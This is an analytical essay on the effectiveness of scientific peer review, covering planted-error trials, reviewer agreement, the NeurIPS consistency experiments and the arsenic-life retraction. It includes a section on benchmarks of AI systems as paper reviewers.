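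Three reviewers find many more errors than one, but 64% is too optimistic if an editor picks them at random, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of reporting each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors, but three reviewers together find 94% of the easy errors and 34% of the hard ones, or 4.9 of the nine (54%). Many of the additional reports are of easy errors that another reviewer has already found.

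The real trials show this unevenness. The *BMJ* figures imply that roughly half of reviewers report biased randomisation, so a panel of three would catch it nearly nine times in ten. The unsupported conclusions in Baxt's manuscript were harder to catch. Since 68% of reviewers missed them, all three reviewers on a panel would miss them about 31% of the time.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. Michael Callaham, one of Baxt's co-authors, reported in 1998 that reviewers whom editors rated highly found twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those with poor ratings. The *BMJ* results also suggest that some reviewers are better than others. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had differed only by luck, the standard deviation of their scores on the first paper would have been at most about 1.4 errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of claims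 for peer review, gives the actual figure as 1.9.

Such differences don't change the average over many papers if editors assign reviewers at random, but they make the share of errors found in any one paper depend on luck. Suppose half of all reviewers report 38% of errors and the other half report 19%. Three of the better reviewers would together report up to 76%, and three of the weaker ones up to 47%. Neither authors nor readers will know which kind of panel reviewed a paper.

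An editor can do better than picking reviewers at random by choosing people who will notice different errors. A pain specialist and a statistician reading the back-pain manuscript would probably find fewer of the same errors than two pain specialists would. But the editor also has to recruit them, and when most invitations fail, the panel often consists of the people who accepted.

### AI reviewers

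AI systems now review papers too, and several groups have tested them on planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tried twelve systems, including one of their own, Skepthical. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download on submissions to a machine learning conference. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to investigate a paper section by section and keep a log of claims that still need checking.

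| Test | Planted errors | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357: mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems | 1% to 81%, depending on the system and field | Measured on unaltered copies |
| Litvak | 100: statistics, study design, causal claims and others | 30% to 71%, depending on the system | Not measured |
| Alharbi | 145: contradictions in numbers, claims and figures | 12%, or 22% when told to check | No overall rate |
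| Fang and colleagues | Logical errors in machine learning papers | 27%, against 21% for the best rival | No overall rate |

The choice of system explains much of the range. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences, found between 1% and 2%. Its much smaller size may explain most of the difference, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to imitate human reviewers learns to overlook errors. Companies have kept upgrading their systems since these tests, so the ranking will not last.

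Instructions mattered nearly as much. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked simply for a referee report, which it wrote after reading the paper but without running any code. Given long, detailed instructions for checking a paper, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts over the course of the test and found 61%. Adding one sentence instructing Alharbi's much weaker models to cross-check numbers and figures roughly doubled their detection rate. These systems could do more checking than they did when asked only for a review. Human reviewers may be similar, though the *BMJ* training produced a smaller gain, which had shrunk six months later.

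Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never downloaded the papers that an author cited, though it could have, and it found only 27% of the false citations in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has a separate component that must read each cited paper, found 47%. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, reading the cited papers gave Skepthical no advantage.

The best systems found between 57% and 73% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues classed as subtle, such as a reversed sign on a minor term in an equation, a slightly wrong number in the abstract, or a typing error. The benchmark deliberately leaves out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation, because people can reasonably disagree about them. The medical trials planted faults close to these, so an AI system's 81% should not be compared with a *BMJ* reviewer's 29%.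 Litvak's errors are a closer match to those in the medical trials, since they include problems of study design and causal inference, but nobody gave the altered papers to human reviewers.

The first version of the errors proved too easy for the models, so Litvak made them harder, mostly by deleting text. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, which a careful reader might have asked for.

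These results also show how much reviewers can overlap in the errors they miss. The best single system in Litvak's test missed 29 in 100 errors. Pooling all the systems helped a great deal, reducing the misses to seven in 100. But if the five best systems had missed errors independently, those five alone would together have missed fewer than one in 100.

### False alarms

The medical trials scored reviewers against a prepared list of planted errors. Mistaken criticisms did not affect the score, and neither did correct criticisms of anything the experimenters had not planted. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would therefore get a perfect score but be useless to an editor. Some reviewers with low scores may have given better advice than their scores suggest, and some with high scores may have made objections that the authors could easily have answered.

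The same problem is more serious for AI reviewers, which can produce objections almost without limit. In one setting, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from text alone described figures the models had not received. Fang and colleagues had people check the evidence behind their system's reviews, and found that 87.2% of the log entries it cited were faithful to the paper. That is reassuring about most of its comments, but an editor would still have to find the ones that relied on the other 12.8% of entries.

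Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by giving each system unaltered copies of the same papers and judging its objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. The setup that found the most errors, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions on the machine learning papers, made 69 objections to the 15 unaltered papers, and nine of them (13%) were clearly false. That is fewer than one false objection per paper, which an author could tolerate. However, other AI models did most of the judging, and a person checked the scoring of only one paper. That check covered the detection of planted errors, not false alarms.

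The errors were concentrated in mathematics. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to the machine learning papers.

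## How well do reviewers judge quality and importance?

The average reviewer in the medical planted-error trials reported at most about a third of the major errors. Those trials tested the wrong skill if review is meant to select and improve papers, the two purposes that *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* lists. Researchers have tested both. They have mostly tested selection of the more valuable papers by checking whether reviewers agree with one another and whether the papers they prefer later prove important.

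### How often two reviewers agree

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts that at least two people had reviewed independently. The average correlation between two reviewers' ratings was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

If two reviewers' ratings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.34, the reviewers will agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.34)/π), compared with 50% by chance. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also reports 61.0% agreement, based on the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 computer-science conferences.

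Some of the 48 studies used categories such as "accept" and "reject", and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The average kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each favour half of all papers, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5%.

True agreement may be even lower. Larger studies found less agreement, probably because small studies were easier to publish when they found a lot. When Bornmann and colleagues gave large studies more weight, the average correlation fell to 0.23. Reviewers agreed about equally often in the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences.

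*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (2013) reports that reviewers for the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* often agreed, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.2. The journal published 76% of the manuscripts it sent to reviewers, and reviewers who favour most papers will often agree by chance.

Low agreement also limits how accurate a reviewer can be. If each rating is the paper's true quality plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.34 between reviewers implies a correlation of √0.34, or 0.58, between one reviewer's rating and true quality. This is a best case, because reviewers can share the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

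### Two committees, the same papers

Editors and conferences combine several reviews, which should reduce the influence of any one reviewer's opinion. NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired its programme, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each chosen paper and split them at random between two copies, without telling them that a second copy existed.

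| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepts papers at random at the experiment's average rate of 22.7%. The two committees would then disagree about a paper with probability 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often, but most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time, compared with 23% under random selection. Cortes and Lawrence think the true value for 2014 could be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

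These results fit the studies of individual reviewers. If two reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.34, the average ratings of two groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of (3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or 0.61. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. In 2021 it rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after authors replied and reviewers conferred.

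Many of the split decisions were close calls. The share of splits in 2021 falls from 23% to 16% if the committees are counted as agreeing whenever one of them had marked its decision as easy to move towards the other's. The chairs also asked the people who had overseen the 203 split papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the respondent thought the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the respondent stood by their committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But in 24 cases, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

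In some splits, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a flaw that the chairs considered fatal. It rejected only four of the 203 split papers for that reason, though the chairs could not count flaws that nobody had noticed.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have had about one in common. Some authors replied in detail only to the committee that liked their paper more, which may have increased the disagreement.

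Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into three parts: the opinion that the paper's reviewers shared, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness and leniency, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. More careful reviewing might not reduce it much. In a survey alongside the 2021 experiment, authors who had written several papers together ranked them by scientific contribution and disagreed with each other about a third of the time. By that measure, they agreed only slightly more often than the conference reviewers who chose the same paper 61% of the time, even though they knew the papers far better than any reviewer could.

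Nobody seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements. Huang simulated second committees using public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference. Between 2017 and 2025, a new committee would have changed an estimated 20% to 25% of decisions, with no clear trend. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat understated disagreement, at least if papers had four reviewers each.

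In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at the conference ICML to either a ban on AI or a rule that allowed limited help from it. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rule. But the researchers did not compare two committees' verdicts on the same paper, and 22.5% of the reviewers who answered a survey about the ban admitted breaking it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI help would make reviewers more consistent.

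### Bailar's objection

John Bailar, the former cancer-journal editor, thought agreement among reviewers was the wrong thing to measure. The title of his 1991 commentary lists reliability among the "inappropriate goals" of peer review. He argued that editors choose reviewers for their different expertise, so too much agreement suggests that some reviewers are redundant and the editor chose badly.

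The back-pain trial shows why this is reasonable. A pain specialist might give it 8 out of 10 because patients need a new painkiller, while a statistician might give it 2 because of the Monday-and-Wednesday rule. Both reviews are useful, and an editor who averaged the scores to 5 would lose the most important fact about the paper. Two statisticians would agree more, but the editor would learn less from their reviews.

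So Bailar is right about what reviewers write, but he is less convincing about their scores. Aczel and colleagues note that editors only rarely ask reviewers to apply different criteria, and that most studies of agreement cover reviewers who rated papers on the same scale. If differences in expertise caused most of the disagreement, similar reviewers should also agree much more than dissimilar ones. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They examined reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, among other things, and found mostly small effects. Grant reviewers may differ from journal reviewers, but this is still evidence against the idea that agreement is low because editors carefully mix specialists.

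The objection is weakest against the NeurIPS results, which compare whole committees. Disagreement within a committee, such as between a theorist and an experimentalist, might be healthy, but two committees from the same pool of reviewers should still usually reach the same decision if they combine their members' views well. Bailar's supporters could plausibly reply that a borderline paper has no correct verdict, but then rejection would often be poor evidence of a paper's quality, and universities and employers treat publication as better evidence than that.

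Bailar's argument is strongest when reviewers are looking for errors, because a varied panel finds more of them. When reviewers rank papers by quality or importance, their differences mostly make the ranking less predictable.

### Whether the chosen papers matter more

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62 of them, and 757 later appeared elsewhere. Papers with better reviews generally got more citations, and papers that editors sent to reviewers got more than papers they rejected without review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

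The last finding is less damning than it sounds. The journals accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared, or 7.6%. If they had picked papers at random, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and none of them about a third of the time. So the result doesn't show that the journals are biased against outstanding work, but it gives no sign that they can recognise it either, even though appearing in a famous journal tends in itself to bring a paper more citations.

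In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), then executive editor of the *British Medical Journal*, defended the reviewers. Bloom pointed out that the journal's research editors choose papers for breadth of interest and likely effect on medical practice, not for future citations. Reviewers also had no part in the 12 desk rejections. Bloom argued that specialists have to assess whether the authors did the work properly and whether the evidence supports their conclusions, while editors routinely decide which papers are most interesting or important, though they often ask the reviewers about that too.

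This is a fair defence of reviewers, but it undermines the claim that their job is to judge importance rather than find errors. According to Bloom, the reviewer's distinctive job is technical assessment, which would include noticing a faulty randomisation. Editors are also not very consistent at the job Bloom gives them. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) describes research in which several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly, because they differed over criteria such as novelty and fit.

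Cortes and Lawrence also checked citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference between the correlations may come from selection, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and small differences between high scores can't predict much. Still, one rejected paper got more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

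Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, reached a more favourable conclusion after surveying authors in ecology about the histories of 10,580 papers. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers later got more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. But authors took 78% of rejected papers to a journal with a lower impact factor (the average number of citations its recent articles receive), where even a good paper may attract fewer readers, so rejection itself may have caused some of the difference in citations. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar standing offer a fairer comparison, and they got 16% fewer citations than papers first submitted there. That suggests some skill in selection, though only 24% of the authors replied, and they seem to have under-reported rejections.

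Citations are a poor measure of importance. Researchers cite a popular laboratory method thousands of times, while a trial that changes how family doctors treat back pain may get few citations because it matters mostly to people who never write papers. Large fields also produce more citations than small ones, and researchers sometimes cite papers to criticise them.

Citations don't measure correctness. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared papers in psychology, economics and general science whose main results other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. A failed replication does not prove that the original result was false, but a reviewer who could predict citations perfectly would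 still not be choosing the most reliable papers.

### Papers before and after review

*Manuscript quality before and after peer review and editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, by Steven Goodman and colleagues (1994), is the best-known test of whether the process improves manuscripts. Forty-four experts who did not know the study's purpose rated 111 accepted manuscripts on 34 aspects of reporting, using versions from before and after review and editing. Scores rose on 33 of the 34 aspects. The share of items scoring at least 3 out of 5 rose from 75% to about 82%, and the average score rose from 3.5 to about 3.7. Weaker manuscripts improved the most.

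The biggest gains were in how authors discussed limitations, how far they generalised, whether they gave confidence intervals and how strongly they worded their conclusions. After such a review, the back-pain authors would probably drop their claim of lasting relief and admit that they had followed patients for only four weeks. They could also admit that their randomisation was faulty, but could not repair it at that stage. The peer-review study had no comparison group and measured reviewing and editing together, so some of the improvement was due to the journal's staff.

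Preprints, which authors post online before a journal accepts them, allow a similar comparison. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues, 2020) found that published papers included 4.7 percentage points more of the information readers need than their own preprints did. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Liam Brierley and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and published abstracts of 184 papers from early 2020. The conclusions had changed in about 17% of the abstracts on COVID-19 and 7% of the others, but most of the changes did not affect their substance.

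Small changes between a preprint and its published version do not necessarily mean that review failed, since a sound paper needs few. Some authors may also have posted their preprint after an earlier journal had reviewed it, which would hide part of the benefit. These comparisons leave out preprints that no journal published, so they can't show how much bad work review kept out of journals. They also can't separate what reviewers contributed from what authors would have fixed anyway.

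Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, looked for stronger studies. In *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* (2007), Tom Jefferson and colleagues included 28, most of which compared different ways of running peer review, such as with and without reviewers' names hidden. Only two examined whether review and editing improve papers. Their results suggested that papers become more readable and better reported, but they covered too few journals to generalise from. Jefferson and colleagues found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, but noted that this did not show that it fails to. A proper test would require journals to publish some randomly chosen papers without review, and few editors would agree to that.

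Review therefore does only moderately well on the purposes its defenders prefer. Reviewers are better than chance at choosing papers, and they seem more useful for screening out weak work than for picking out the best. They probably also help authors report their work more fully and make more modest claims. People who say the planted-error trials tested the wrong skill can cite these benefits, but they have no good evidence that reviewers judge importance better than they find errors.

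## Is a low detection rate a failure if review was meant to judge plausibility?

People who defend peer review against the planted-error trials usually argue from its purpose. They say that a practice fails only if it doesn't do what it is for, and that peer review is for judging whether a paper is relevant and plausible. On this view, a reviewer who misses errors hasn't failed.

The general claim about failure is mostly right, though people can reasonably criticise a practice for the resources it uses or for what it leads others to believe. The claim about purpose is harder to defend. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021) argues for abolishing review before publication and reports that writers on the subject usually describe its purpose as quality control. Horbach and Halffman found that most scholars see peer review as a filter between good and bad science, though they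 disagree about whether it should protect the integrity of the literature. Neither description requires reviewers to verify results, but errors are one of the things that make science bad.

The argument also assumes that someone can judge plausibility well without noticing errors, though its defenders seldom say so. This is true for some errors. The zeros in the back-pain spreadsheet leave no trace in the manuscript, and a reviewer who finds the result believable has judged it competently. Heesen and Bright quote a criminologist who wrote that reading a paper "is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". But a reviewer should still notice obvious errors in the manuscript itself.

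### Errors that make a claim implausible

A physicist writing on a University of Waikato blog says that a reviewer checks whether the method is suitable, the results are plausible and the conclusions are valid, without repeating the author's work. By that description, some of the misses in the medical trials were failures to judge plausibility. Roughly half of the *BMJ* reviewers did not report biased randomisation, and 68% of Baxt's did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, though both faults could be seen without the raw data.

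A Discover blogger described a cancer study in *Nature Cell Biology* in which identical images supposedly showed different mice. Anonymous readers pointed this out on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and the journal retracted the study three months after publishing it. The blogger understood why busy, unpaid reviewers don't look for such things, but argued that review has little point if it can't detect problems this serious.

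Trisha Greenhalgh makes the best reply in her letter to Times Higher Education. She thinks the *BMJ*'s staff treated review as a technical task of spotting errors, when it is a scholarly task of interpretation and judgement. A reviewer can see that a paper is hopeless without listing everything wrong with it, so it would be fairer to score reviewers on their recommendations than on how many errors they list. Reviewers do better on that measure. In the *BMJ* trial, 70% recommended rejecting the first test paper. If three such reviewers voted independently, the majority would reject it 78% of the time.

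In Baxt's trial, though, the reviewers' verdicts do not make up for the errors they missed. About 41% of the reviewers recommended accepting or revising the manuscript. Asking for revisions is not approval, but it suggests that the reviewer thought the paper could be saved.

### The arsenic paper

In December 2010 the journal *Science* published online a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and 11 colleagues about a bacterium from Mono Lake in California. All known organisms need phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. The researchers grew the bacterium with plenty of arsenic and, they believed, too little phosphorus to live on. They concluded that it could use arsenic instead, even in its DNA. NASA, which had helped fund the work, held a press conference about what the finding meant for the search for extraterrestrial life.

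Other scientists objected at once. The biologist Norman Pace blamed "naive investigators and bad reviewers", and Shelley Copley said the paper should not have been published. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, noted that many prominent critics received money from the same NASA programme as the study, so they had no obvious interest in attacking it.

Sanders (2025), in *The 'arsenic life' paper's retraction is good*, lists faults that a reader could have found at the time. Arsenic cannot form the stable chemical bonds that DNA needs. The bacterium's survival in arsenic did not show that it used arsenic, just as bacteria can resist an antibiotic without using it. It was most likely living on traces of phosphate that had contaminated the growth medium, and data in the paper's supplement pointed to this problem. Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, had campaigned for years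 for the paper's retraction, but other critics made similar points in 2010.

The three reviewers of the "arseniclife" paper were delighted with it. *USA Today* obtained their reports through a freedom-of-information request, and Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) reprinted the opening passages. One reviewer called the work "a rare pleasure" to review and "just about publishable as is". Another had only a few minor points about presentation.

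These openings make the reviewers look more careless than they were. Kent Anderson, who defended the review process in The Scholarly Kitchen, looked at the full reports and found them thorough. A reviewer asked how little phosphate the bacterium would need to grow as well as it had in the arsenic medium. The authors answered that they had no evidence yet and would do the experiment for their next publication. Anderson thinks this experiment might have exposed the mistake, but that reviewers can't force authors to redo experiments. Editors can, however, refuse to publish until the authors have done one, so the exchange makes the journal look worse, though it is to the reviewer's credit.

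Anderson concluded that the reviewers had checked the paper's validity about as well as anyone could expect, and had judged its relevance very well. Because the paper appeared in *Science*, thousands of scientists saw it and could criticise it. Mike Taylor, a researcher, replied beneath the post that this came close to saying that famous journals should choose papers for being sensational. Sanders rejects the same defence, arguing that a journal can't justify printing bad science by also printing the rebuttals, and that *Science* would not publish a paper claiming that the Earth doesn't spin just to stimulate debate.

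Anderson is right about relevance. The claim would have mattered to every biologist if true, and fewer people would probably have tried to test it if it had appeared in a little-read journal. But reviewers are also supposed to judge the plausibility of a paper's findings, which Anderson's own post lists among the things that should determine where the paper appears. The reviewers failed at this, since the critics of December 2010 found the claim incredible before anyone had tried to repeat the experiments.

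The reviewers thought the evidence was solid and didn't recognise that they were taking a gamble. This weakens the defence that a great journal should sometimes gamble on an incredible claim because a few of them turn out to be true.

### A purpose stated after the mistake

Anderson's defence is also suspiciously hard to refute. By Anderson's standard, review has worked if a journal publishes a true paper, and it has also worked if the journal publishes a false one that readers then discredit, because review found the right readers. Anderson was writing after readers had discredited the paper, and a purpose named once the outcome is known can be made to fit any outcome. The physician in The Rheumatologist likewise said that peer review "was not designed to detect fraud" while discussing a paper that had already passed review at the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

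Oransky and Marcus collected so many statements of this kind that they asked what was left for review to do. They quote an Elsevier executive who said in an interview that spotting ethical problems was not a reviewer's role, and who compared a journal to a shop where someone steals a pair of shoes. The thief is to blame, but a shop that never watched its shelves would still have to explain why.

Defenders can answer that nobody invented these disclaimers to excuse a recent scandal, because some are much older than these failures. From 1752, the Royal Society declined to vouch for the papers it printed, and Chubin and colleagues told the Supreme Court much the same before its 1993 ruling. But the Society wrote its disclaimer after John Hill had ridiculed its journal, so it too followed an embarrassment. And if Greenhalgh is right about the *BMJ*'s staff, they thought spotting errors was the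 reviewer's job when they designed the trial, before they knew how badly reviewers would do.

Review can fail by Anderson's standard, which makes the standard less empty than it first looks. Anderson thinks review fails when a paper reaches readers who can't or won't challenge it, and accuses very large journals of burying papers in this way. Researchers could test that by comparing how many papers in different journals attract replications or critical replies.

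Plausibility judgments can be tested too. Editors could list in advance the faults that a competent reader should notice without seeing the data, then plant only those in a test manuscript. A defender of peer review who thinks the existing trials were unfair could help write the list. It would be hard to justify leaving out biased randomisation or unsupported conclusions.

### What readers can infer from the label

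Even if reviewers do everything that journals ask, journals may have led other people to expect more. Heesen and Bright observe that journalists often ask whether a result has passed peer review and treat a "yes" as enough to make it serious science. According to Oransky and Marcus, journal editors encourage this by telling journalists to write only about peer-reviewed work. Richard Smith, in his book *The Trouble With Medical Journals*, described reviewed work as "in some sense blessed". *Predatory Journals, Retractions, and Manipulation*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, suggests that peer review appeals to judges because it seems more concrete than the other factors they must weigh.

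A reviewer cannot control any of this and is not at fault if a university later treats a cautious recommendation as proof. Journals have less of an excuse, because the peer-review label helps them attract authors and subscribers. Old disclaimers don't help them much. The Royal Society put its notice where readers could see it but dropped it decades ago, and an editor who says the same thing in an interview does not reach the family doctor who reads the back-pain trial.

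Heesen and Bright concede that the peer-reviewed label tells outsiders that at least one fairly disinterested expert thought a paper worth showing to the public. In *Bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the statistician Andrew Gelman thinks people like peer review because the alternatives seem to be politics and favours for friends.

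A calculation suggests how much more a reader can infer. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 have a serious flaw. It accepts half of the 700 sound papers, or 350. Its three reviewers together catch a flaw 64% of the time, the optimistic estimate from the *BMJ* trial, and the journal rejects the 192 papers in which they catch one. The editors mistake the other 108 flawed papers for sound ones and accept half of them, or 54. The journal therefore publishes 404 papers, of which 54, or about 13%, are flawed.

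Suppose journals reject every paper in which reviewers detect a flaw, and accept the remaining flawed papers at the same rate as sound ones. If *f* is the flawed share of submissions and *d* is the detection rate, the flawed share of published papers is *f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)]. The acceptance rate for sound papers cancels out, so under these assumptions a journal doesn't become more reliable just by rejecting more papers. Its reliability depends heavily on how many flaws reviewers catch, and on whether they could have seen them.

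| Change to the example | Flawed share of published papers |
|---|---|
| No change | 13% |
| One reviewer, who catches 29% of flaws | 23% |
| Some flaws are harder to find, so three reviewers catch 54% | 16% |
| Each flawed paper has two flaws, and reviewers have a separate 64% chance of catching each | 5% |
| Of the 300 flawed papers, 100 have flaws that do not show in the manuscript | 20% |

The fall in the share of flawed papers from 30% to 13% is useful to a researcher deciding what to read. Finding 100 sound papers would take about 143 submissions but only 115 published papers. The fall is less useful to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a particular drug, because more than one in eight published papers is still flawed and all of them carry the same "peer-reviewed" label. Reviewers would have to catch nearly 98% of flaws to bring that share down to 1%.

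The filter also takes little time. At three hours for each of three reviewers, 1,000 papers take 9,000 hours. If the reviewers caught nothing, the journal would publish 150 flawed papers instead of 54, so they keep out 96, or one for about every 94 hours of review. In the same hours, they also help to select and improve papers. Repeating the studies would take far more work, so it is unfair to condemn reviewers for missing what only such a laborious check would find.

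Heesen and Bright object that reviewers could devote the hours they spend reviewing to research instead. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a published reply, argues that they overlook the drawbacks of changing the system and the ways review before publication may help avoid bias.

However, a rejected paper can still be published elsewhere. Suppose all 596 rejected papers go, unchanged, to a second journal that works the same way. About 20% of the papers it publishes will be flawed. If authors keep submitting until a journal accepts, every flawed paper eventually appears, and the flawed share of the whole literature returns to 30%. Some authors fix the flaw or give up, but Heesen and Bright still have good reason to say that passing review somewhere reveals little about a paper's quality.

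### Leaving errors for later readers

Defenders often add that other scientists will find whatever reviewers miss. *Re: A Note of Caution About "Reforming the System"*, a message archived at the University of Southampton, gives the boldest version of this argument, which is that a false finding does no harm if nobody builds on it, and that any work that does build on it will fail and expose it.

But people can use a finding without building on it. Prescribing the back-pain tablet doesn't test the trial's result. Back pain often gets better by itself, so a doctor may see patients recover and never suspect a problem.

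Scrutiny also depends on someone choosing to do it. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), the historian Melinda Baldwin recalls a political science paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green that passed review at *Science*. David Broockman, then a graduate student, exposed irregularities in the data, although most of his mentors and colleagues had discouraged him from looking so closely because they feared that a reputation as a troublemaker would keep him from getting a job. Times Higher Education's *Let's review the peer review process* (2013) says that even basic errors can be extremely hard to correct within a reasonable time.

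The arsenic paper got far more scrutiny than most papers do. *Science* held back the print version for six months, then published it in June 2011 with eight critical comments and a reply from the authors. In July 2012 it published two studies showing that the bacterium tolerated arsenic but did not build it into its molecules. The refutation took about 19 months, which is quick, but *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025. By then, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025), other publications had cited the paper 326 times, though some of those citations came from the critiques.

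Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, said in the retraction notice that the paper's experiments did not support its key conclusions. He did not allege fraud. In 2012 the journal's editors retracted papers on their own initiative only for manipulated data, but the journal had since expanded its grounds for retraction. In a separate blog post, Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, wrote that the researchers had not purified the DNA and similar molecules enough before testing them for arsenic, and that the results came from contamination.

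All 11 surviving authors opposed the retraction. Most of them signed a letter arguing that scientists normally dispute how well evidence supports a conclusion, and that such disputes are no reason to withdraw a paper. They also defended their data partly by saying that reviewers had approved them, though editors warn against relying on the "peer-reviewed" label in this way. One author, Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that the team had answered the contamination argument in 2011.

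Some people who thought the "arsenic life" paper was wrong also disliked its retraction. In *Science finally retracts the 2010 "arsenic life" paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon* (2025), the biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True wanted a disclaimer instead, and mainly blamed reviewers for letting shoddy data into the literature. In Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026), the chemist Martyn Poliakoff asks whether a "health warning" would have been enough. But Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the critiques appeared, told Retraction Watch that journals should retract clearly incorrect papers much more often, because they waste other scientists' time.

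Whether or not the retraction was right, the editors' reason for it counts against the argument from purpose. Reviewers can often judge from a manuscript whether the experiments support the conclusions, and many journals ask them to. Thorp and Vinson relied partly on the 2012 studies, which no reviewer could have seen, but one of the 2011 comments had already raised the purification problem. The editors named the peer review process and their own editorial decisions among the causes, and accepted responsibility. They therefore regard what Anderson called a success as a failure.

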